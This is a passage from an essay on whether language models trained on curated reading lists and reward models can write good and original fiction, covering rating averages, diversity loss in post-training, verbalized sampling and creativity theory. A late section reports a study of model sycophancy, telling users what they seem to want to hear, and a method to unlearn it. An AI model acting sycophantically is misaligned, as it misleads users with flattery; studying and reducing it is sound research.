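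Branwen's point about selecting hard also holds up in a rough calculation, but the benefit depends on how closely individual readers agree with the average. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10,000 stories by average score is typically about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. For Goodreads readers, the correlation between the average and one reader's ratings was about 0.23, so a typical reader would place that story only 0.9 standard deviations above the mean (3.85 × 0.23), or ahead of about four in five stories.

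For the professional writers who judged students' stories, the correlation was 0.73, and the same story would seem better than more than 99% of the others. So changing the raters matters more than Branwen allows, at least if the eventual readers have the same training as the raters.

### *The Scream* and the reward model

Image scoring can be used to test how a single score treats unusual art. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined HPSv3, a reward model that scores pictures for general appeal and for how well they fit a description. It gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while attractive AI-generated images typically score between 10 and 15. About 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86, which would place them tenth out of 12 on a ranking of image generators.

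These scores may accurately predict what most people like. Many people might choose a glossy AI image over *The Scream* if they did not know the painting was famous, much as readers in Porter and Machery's study preferred ChatGPT's poems. Guo and colleagues agree that HPSv3 has not failed technically, but they object to its aim, because a developer who trains an image generator to raise the score is treating average appeal as the standard for all pictures.

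Some of their results are harder to excuse as a matter of taste. They edited pictures of happy people to look angry, frightened or sad, then had HPSv3 score both versions against a description of the negative emotion. HPSv3 scored the edited picture higher only 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP, a model that matches images to text and wasn't trained on preferences, did so between 79% and 96% of the time. DanceFlux, an image generator heavily trained towards popular taste, also produced angry faces that BLIP rated much less angry than those from the generator it was based on. Similar training might also explain the uplifting morals in Kirsch's ChatGPT stories.

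The way developers select labels probably contributes. HPSv3's annotators had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time to qualify, and its developers used only pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. This makes the labels consistent but excludes pictures people disagree about. Ismayilzada and colleagues similarly kept only creativity ratings with full agreement, and they acknowledge that this may hide real differences of opinion.

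Guo and colleagues accept that a default that pleases most people is sensible, as long as users can ask for something else and get it. They point out that Google's Nano Banana handles both conventional and deliberately ugly pictures well, so meeting unusual requests needn't make a model worse for the majority.

### Scores for groups, reviewers and single readers

Developers could give each group of readers its own score, but this works only if the members of each group agree. When Chakrabarty and colleagues had people compare excerpts, general readers agreed far less about quality than trained writers did, so a single score for general readers would describe few of them well. Grouping readers by taste might work better than grouping them by education. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) fitted a separate model to each reader's preferences, found which features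 of a text mattered most to that reader, and grouped readers with similar profiles.

Some evidence from image models suggests that training on a narrower taste does less damage. The developers of Flux Krea trained it on their own team's preferences instead of the public's, and in Guo and colleagues' tests it followed requests for unconventional pictures better than other versions of Flux. But the developers also started from a version with less previous training, so their taste may not explain the result.

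One practical advantage of conditioning on named reviewers, as the first commenter's documents would allow, is that a critic may have published hundreds of reviews, far more than most readers will ever write for a developer. A user who usually agrees with a particular critic could ask for a story that critic would admire. Branwen is right that this brings in individual taste indirectly, but for a user who has found a critic they agree with, that is a reason to do it. It helps less if no critic shares the user's taste.

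Personal reward models need data that tracks individuals, and researchers have begun to collect it. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset for personalising creative writing. *Rushes* (Xu, Leandro and colleagues) reports 44,226 choices by 8,167 players of interactive stories, with an identifier for each player. This addresses Branwen's complaint about lost identities, but it averages only about five choices per player, so a model would have to infer most of a player's taste from other people who made similar choices.

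It is unclear how well personal scores work for fiction. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that reward models' scores for personalised answers correlated at only about 0.3 with human ratings. People also find it hard to guess what a stranger would like. The human annotators agreed only moderately among themselves, and the researchers say that the user should ideally be the judge.

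Other projects reduce the need for ratings from each reader. *StoryLens* (2026) describes a reader by a profile of preferences on several dimensions and trains a reward model to guide how stories are rewritten for that profile. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) uses five simulated readers, including one with literary taste and one who likes genre fiction. A language model scores each story on 11 criteria, and each simulated reader weights them differently. Simulated readers are convenient for testing a method, but fixed weights are much easier to learn than the taste of a person who likes long sentences in one book and dislikes them in the next. Branwen later wrote, in *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing*, that personalisation together with intensive search seemed critical for getting beyond mediocre results.

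His objection to averages is weakest where the writing is bad. Readers who disagree about A and B may all give up on a story with too many characters and a shifting point of view, like one that Fein and colleagues found among the losers. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) roughly shows how much people's requirements overlap, though it covers answers to questions, not fiction. Reward models with no information about the user picked the answer that suited that user 70 to 75% of the time, because many users want the same things, such as a clear structure. The researchers attribute the remaining gap of more than 20 points to personal preference, but some of it may be ordinary error.

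An average score is a reasonable way to discard the worst of a hundred drafts, but a poor way to choose among the best ten. A developer who is only sorting drafts can use the average to narrow them to ten, then let the reader choose. Training a model to raise its average score has no such natural stopping point, because the score can keep rising after the writing is competent, as the model drops whatever some readers love and others dislike.

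## Whether such a model can produce something new

Premise 5 is that the model's writing can be new as well as good. This is hard to meet with a reading list, which contains only works that people have already accepted, because many of the most admired works changed what people would accept. In 1850 a curator could have filled a list with superb verse in rhyme and metre. Five years later Walt Whitman published *Leaves of Grass*, in long unrhymed lines with no regular metre, and little on the list would have suggested writing that way.

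### Originality that sets an example

Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement*, defines genius as a talent for producing things for which nobody can state a definite rule. Originality is its first property, but Kant adds that there can be "original nonsense", so works of genius must also be exemplary, meaning that other people can use them as a standard. This resembles the standard definition of creativity but has a stricter idea of value, because a poem must give readers a new standard instead of only satisfying the ones they already have.

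Kant says later artists should treat such a work as a model "not for imitation, but for following". A follower learns from it that the old rules were optional and goes on to make something equally independent, while an imitator reproduces its features. Kant admits that following is hard to explain, but he is clearer about how it fails. Pupils turn the great work into a set of rules, and the worst of them copy even its blemishes, which the genius left in only because removing them would have weakened the whole. Next-word training has the same fault, since it makes a model more likely to reproduce an author's lapses as well as the inventive choices.

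Kant also separates genius from taste, which he calls "merely a critical, not a productive faculty". A reward model is a fair mechanical counterpart of taste in this sense, because it can select and reject drafts but something else has to supply them. Kant thought that when taste and originality conflict in a work, originality should give way, so he would not have minded a reward model that rejects strange drafts. He would have questioned whether an imitator's drafts included anything worth keeping.

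Kant's argument that nobody can learn genius is weaker than his description of it. He writes that Newton could show every step that led to his discoveries, but Homer could not show how his ideas came together, because he did not know. That may be true, but Homer could still have learned how to put them together. People learn the grammar of their own language from examples and mostly can't explain it afterwards, and neural networks learn in much the same way.

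### Combining, exploring and transforming

Margaret Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity, which helps identify the kinds of novelty that are in doubt. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, she describes combinational creativity as combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity finds things that an accepted style allows but nobody has made yet, such as a new sonnet. Transformational creativity changes the style itself. In the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), Boden writes that the deepest cases involve thinking something that the person's existing style of thought had ruled out.

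Learning from a reading list does not obviously stop a model from combining or exploring. A large model is trained on text about more subjects than any person could study, so it has more ideas to combine. The models that Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned on single authors explored those authors' styles with some success.

Transforming a style is harder, because it requires finding a rule worth dropping and then writing well enough without it that other people see why it was dropped. Dropping a rule is easy in itself. Anyone can remove the requirement that a poem rhyme, and a program could list a hundred such deletions in a second, but most of them would produce nothing worth reading.

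Boden's definition is also awkward to apply to a language model, which gives every sequence of words a probability above zero. Strictly speaking, no poem is impossible for it, although in practice developers often cut off the least likely words when generating text. The model's equivalent of a style that a person couldn't have thought of is a style it would almost never produce. So for a model the boundary between exploring and transforming is a matter of degree, and anything that makes unlikely text even less likely narrows the range that counts as exploring.

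### Kafka's precursors

The Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges complicates the idea that a new style comes from outside the old works. *A Summary and Analysis of Jorge Luis Borges' 'Kafka and His Precursors'* (Tearle, 2022) describes an essay in which Borges collects earlier writing that reminds him of Kafka, including Zeno's paradox about motion, parables by Kierkegaard and a poem by Robert Browning. These pieces resemble Kafka but don't all resemble one another. Borges argues that without Kafka, nobody would have noticed that they had anything in common, and that in this sense every writer creates his own precursors.

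This partly supports the reading-list proposal. If some of what readers call Kafkaesque was already present in Zeno and Browning, a model trained on them might be able to reach it by combining what it learned from them. But it also weakens the proposal, because a curator in 1900 would have had no reason to put those works together. Critics admired Browning for other things, and none could have praised his poem for anticipating Kafka, so their verdicts don't identify the material for the new style, even if it is on the list.

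### What else writers draw on

Human writers learn from past works too, so the objection applies to them as well unless they have something a model lacks. One candidate is experience. Kant describes the imagination as making "a second nature" out of material that actual nature supplies, so a poet reworks experience as well as other poems. Holyoak's sea grass is an example. Writers also hear other people talk, follow other arts, and read newspapers and letters. Whitman was a journalist who loved opera, and readers have long heard the English Bible in his lines.

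Much of that is available to a model, because pretraining covers journalism, scripture, letters and transcripts of speech as well as literature. But a model can't get from text what nobody has written down yet, which is the part of Kirsch's argument that still holds.

Writers also have a motive for departing from what they have read. A poet who has read a thousand poems that compare old age to a sunset gets tired of the comparison, expects readers to be tired of it too, and looks for something else. Next-word training has the opposite effect on a model. If a thousand poems in the collection make the comparison, the model reduces its error by assigning it a higher probability in the next one. Developers could add a reward for being different, but a list of admired works doesn't provide one.

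### How a liking for the familiar sharpens a model's habits

Ratings could supply that reward, but they seem more likely to do the reverse. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a short derivation of why.

Preference training usually has two aims, to raise the score *r* and to keep the model close to its starting point. A constant, β, sets how much the second aim counts. Mathematicians know what the best compromise looks like. Each text *y* gets a new probability proportional to its old probability multiplied by an amount that grows with its score:

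new(y) ∝ old(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Now suppose that raters reward merit but also slightly prefer text that feels familiar. Zhang and colleagues measure familiarity by the logarithm of the probability that the base model gives the text, and use α for the strength of the preference:

r(y) = merit(y) + α × ln old(y)

Putting the second formula into the first turns the liking for the familiar into an extra power of the old probability:

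new(y) ∝ old(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(merit(y) / β)

If α is above zero, the power is above 1. When texts have equal merit, the last factor cancels out, and training raises their old probabilities to that power and rescales them to add up to 1. Say the base model ends a story with a reunion 60% of the time and with a parting 40% of the time, and readers think the endings are equally good. With a power of 5, the probabilities become proportional to 0.6⁵ and 0.4⁵, or about 0.078 and 0.010, so the trained model chooses the reunion about 88% of the time and the parting about 12%.

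The effect on rare choices is much greater. An opening that the base model writes once for every 20 conventional ones would, at the same power, appear once for every 3.2 million. It keeps its original share only if raters find it better than the conventional opening by α × ln 20, or about 3α.

To test whether raters have this preference, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a collection of rated answers to users' requests. Raters still tended to find the more typical answer in each pair more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another.

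These figures show the direction of the effect better than its size. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and typical wording may be clearer, in which case the raters were right to prefer it. HelpSteer also isn't a collection of fiction. And the researchers measured typicality per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole text, so we can't use 0.57 to calculate the power for a short story, and the power of 5 in the example is only an illustration.

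The direction matters because, as with readers' preference for easy poems, more ratings of the same kind won't correct it.

### Where the variety goes

Other training stages also narrow a model, and one of them may narrow it more than preference training does. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two versions of Olmo 3 through their later training. They had each version answer every prompt 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Zhang and colleagues did something similar for poems with the Tulu 3 models, which start from Llama 3.1. The table shows the variety lost at each stage as a share of the base model's.

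| Model and task | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, 15 tasks | 62% lost | 4% lost | 4% regained |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 15 tasks | 38% lost | 23% lost | 5% lost |
| Tulu 3 70B, poems | 54% lost | 22% lost | Not given |

In all of them, fine-tuning removed more variety than preference training did, so raters' taste for the familiar can explain only part of the loss. The fine-tuning examples, which other language models wrote, seem to matter a great deal. The Think version lost the most variety, and its examples came from just two models. The developers then retrained it on answers from a wider range of sources to make the Instruct version, which typically recovered about 40% of the lost variety.

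A reading list of human fiction might therefore do less damage. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning does not inherently narrow a model's output. Depending on the model and the texts, it can raise or lower the variety of the output towards that of the training texts. This gives a curator reason to choose a broad list and to be cautious about adding preference training afterwards.

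The loss of variety and the gain in quality are clearest in stories. Karouzos and colleagues used a measure that would be 1 if all 16 stories were alike and 16 if they had nothing in common. The base model scored 6.9 and the fully trained versions about 2.6. GPT-4.1 mini judged the trained versions' stories better than the base model's more than 97% of the time, although language models often favour the kind of prose that other language models write. The Think version's vocabulary became much more varied as its stories became more alike, so a reader who looked only at the wording could easily miss the similarity.

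Losing some of this variety did no harm, because base models produce a lot of bad output, which varies widely. Where answers are either right or wrong, the variety lost among correct answers can be measured separately. Correct answers accounted for 38% of the lost variety on a set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. The same calculation isn't possible for stories, because they can't be marked correct or incorrect.

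### Original poems and pleasant poems

The editors of *I Am Code*, a book of AI poetry, had complained that newer models wrote worse poems the more training they had in behaving well. West and Potts (2025) tested this in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, using the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and two versions with further training. Each model wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. For each subject, people compared pairs from a set of 15 poems, five by each model, and chose the more original poem, the more pleasant one, or the one they preferred, depending on the task.

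The base model wrote the most original poem on each of the four subjects, but never the most pleasant one. Its coffee poem ends "wake up brain!", while another model's poem calls coffee "a soothing friend". The base model's poem was preferred overall on one subject, and other models' poems were preferred on the other three.

The experiment was so small that the base model would have won all four contests about once in 81 tries even if the models had been equally original. Its poems may also have seemed original partly because they were odd, and under the standard definition an odd poem with no other merit isn't creative.

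The correlations are more useful to a curator than the wins. Across the poems, people's preferences correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. A reward model trained on those preferences, however accurate, would learn to value pleasantness but learn practically nothing about originality. A developer who wants ratings to encourage originality would be safer asking raters to judge it directly.

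West and Potts found the same narrowing in a task where taste should hardly matter. They asked the models for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base model's answers were spread fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 7, which people also favor. One of the trained 70B models answered 7 most of the time. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 would turn a slight preference into a strong one in this way, though the experiment doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

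### Many models and one river

A reader who is bored with one model may not get anything very different from another. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Plotted by meaning, the 1,250 answers formed two clusters, a larger one in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver.

Across 100 open-ended requests, answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Some answers shared whole phrases. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues suggest that the companies may use similar data, or that some models have learned from text written by other models, but the companies don't publish enough about their training to confirm either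 explanation.

It is hard to judge how bad this is without knowing how similar people's answers would be. The paper's comparison is with answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. The paper acknowledges that this is not a matched comparison, since two answers about time are bound to be more alike than an answer about time and one about phone cases. If 1,250 people had to come up with a metaphor about time on the spot, many would say that it was a river. But a person usually gives that answer once, while a popular model may give it to a million users.

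### Counting phrases that nobody has used

Rewarding originality requires a way to measure it. The easiest is to count word sequences that don't occur in a very large collection of existing text. The Creativity Index, which Lu and colleagues proposed in 2024, works largely like this. By that measure too, models become less creative after preference training. For a while the index looked like a convenient substitute for human judges.

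In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) checked this kind of measure against the opinions of 26 professional writers. The writers closely read 50 passages of fiction from the *New Yorker* and 50 that Olmo models had written from summaries of those passages. For each selected expression, they recorded whether it made sense by itself, whether it fitted the context and whether it was novel. An expression counted as creative if it met all three criteria.

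The writers judged about 9% of the expressions with the most unusual word sequences to be creative, compared with about 7% of all expressions. Unusual wording is therefore associated with creativity, but far too weakly to serve as a measure of it.

One writer praised "Even when you're here, you're not here", a line from a human story, although its words are ordinary. GPT-5 wrote that somebody said the morning blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". Probably nobody had written that before, but the writers thought it didn't belong in the passage. Unusual wording was less likely than usual wording to fit its context in the Olmo models' passages, but not in the *New Yorker* stories. Pushing the Olmo models towards rarer phrases would therefore have produced more phrases that didn't fit.

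Saakyan and colleagues also tested five passages each from GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. The odds that an expression was creative were about half those for the human writers, and about the same as for the much weaker Olmo models. Ten passages are very few, both models date from 2025, and *New Yorker* fiction is a high standard. More encouragingly for developers, a language model's novelty ratings agreed with expert writers' preferences better than counts of word sequences did.

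### Rewarding originality and value together

Developers should be careful about how they combine usefulness and originality, as Kim and Runco's formula shows. If a safe line scores 0.9 for usefulness and 0.1 for originality, a nonsensical line scores the reverse, and a decent line scores 0.5 for both, adding the scores gives all three lines the same total. The formula instead takes the square root of the product, which gives the first two lines 0.3 and the third 0.5. A model trained on the sum could do equally well by writing the original nonsense that worried Kant.

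*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists several methods that reward answers for being both good and unusual. One selects good but rare answers as examples for preference training. Another gives unusual answers more weight during the training itself, much as Ismayilzada and colleagues did with psychologists' data. Such methods counteract the extra power in Zhang and colleagues' formula because they reward the model for departing from the typical answer, whereas raters would penalize it.

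Zhang and colleagues' own remedy, verbalized sampling, needs no training. The user asks for five stories instead of one, each with its probability, and can add that the probabilities should be low. When asked directly for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", a model began three times with a woman called Elara who had vanished and left her side of the bed cold. With the new prompt, it wrote about an email from an old friend, the death of the last star and a DJ who collapses at his turntables.

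By an automatic measure, the method made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. People who rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar) noticed smaller differences:

| Kind of text | Asking for one | Asking for five | Asking for five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

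For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for five rather than from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) similarly found that on questions with many right answers, verbalized sampling did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or worse. Verbalized sampling seems to help more with stories and poems.

The method shows that a trained model still contains much of the variety it rarely displays. But Zhang and colleagues want the method to recover the range of the base model. They count it a success that when a model listed American states this way, its probabilities closely matched how often the states appear in a large collection of web text. Recovering that range brings back what people have already written, in roughly the proportions in which they wrote it. This helps a model combine and explore ideas within the range, but gives it no particular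 help in going beyond it.

### Unlearning flattery

*Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (Ling, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that improves creativity scores without any creative examples. Ling, Kong and colleagues suspected that models write dull stories partly because they have learned sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

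The researchers gave a model 400 prompts with an added instruction to be sycophantic and kept its replies. They then removed the instruction and trained the model to make those replies less likely. At first the training mostly suppressed openings such as "You are absolutely right!" and left the flattery after them intact, so the researchers gave the first 15 tokens of each reply much less weight.

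They tried this on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and compared each with its original version:

| Test | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against the original, scored by a LitBench reward model | – | 88.2% | – | 70.5% |
| Creative Writing v3, scored by a language model | 40.2 | 42.0 | 31.1 | 34.2 |
| Naming unrelated nouns | 81.6 | 82.5 | 71.3 | 73.2 |

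The win rates are impressive, but the other gains are small, and no people read the stories. The reward model learned from Reddit votes, so an 88% win rate is a prediction that those voters would prefer the new stories. In Fein and colleagues' own test, its scores were less reliable on stories written by models. Until readers compare the stories, the modest improvement on Creative Writing v3 is probably the better guide.

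Ling and colleagues say they have not established that reducing sycophancy causes the improvement. Their control experiments make it less likely that unlearning just any material would have the same effect. In one, Llama unlearned different material. Its score for naming unrelated nouns rose to 87.2, the highest in the study, but its stories won only 4.5% of comparisons with the original model's. A developer who used only the noun test would have wrongly concluded that the model had improved.

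This result matters for the reading-list proposal because the curator contributed nothing to it. Some of what makes models' writing dull, like the clichés that disappeared when Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, seems to come from later training, and removing it may help as much as adding good books. Neither result involves a new style, however, and a less obsequious model may simply write familiar stories better.

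### A model whose reading stops in 1850

Current models are poor subjects for a test of transformational creativity, because their training data includes nearly every famous break with the past, along with its imitators. A model that writes free verse, for example, has already been trained on Whitman. A fairer test would be whether a model trained only on text from before a given date could produce a style that people invented later.

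Suppose the date is 1850. The developers would have to exclude modern introductions to old books, misdated scans and anything else that might expose the model to the later style. They would also have far less text than the trillions of tokens that went into Olmo 3, so a failure might only show that the model was too weak to write well in any style. So the model would first have to produce competent verse of the kind people wrote in 1850.

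The developers could then measure how improbable *Leaves of Grass* is under the model, compared with ordinary poems from 1855. That would show how far the new style was from existing poetry, but not whether the model could produce it. Testing that would require the model to write, which makes Borges's point a practical problem. Among a million drafts, a few would probably have long, unrhymed, irregular lines. A modern reader could pick them out at once, but only because they know Whitman. A fair test would have to select drafts using only the judgments available in 1850, for example through a reward model trained on reviews from before that date.

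Such a reward model would probably give free verse a low score, because it learned from reviews that praised poems for other qualities. Yet at least one reader could recognise the new standard before it was widely accepted. Several reviewers attacked *Leaves of Grass*, but Ralph Waldo Emerson, whose taste came entirely from earlier books and his own life, wrote to Whitman within weeks to congratulate him. A developer who averaged the first reviews would have lost Emerson's opinion among the others, so the test would need a separate score for each critic, and the developer would have to be willing to act on one critic's enthusiasm.

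The test would also need a fair human comparison. Thousands of people were writing poetry in English in the 1850s. They had the same books as the model and their own lives to draw on, yet very few wrote anything like Whitman's line. If the model failed in a few hundred attempts, it would have done no worse than most of them.
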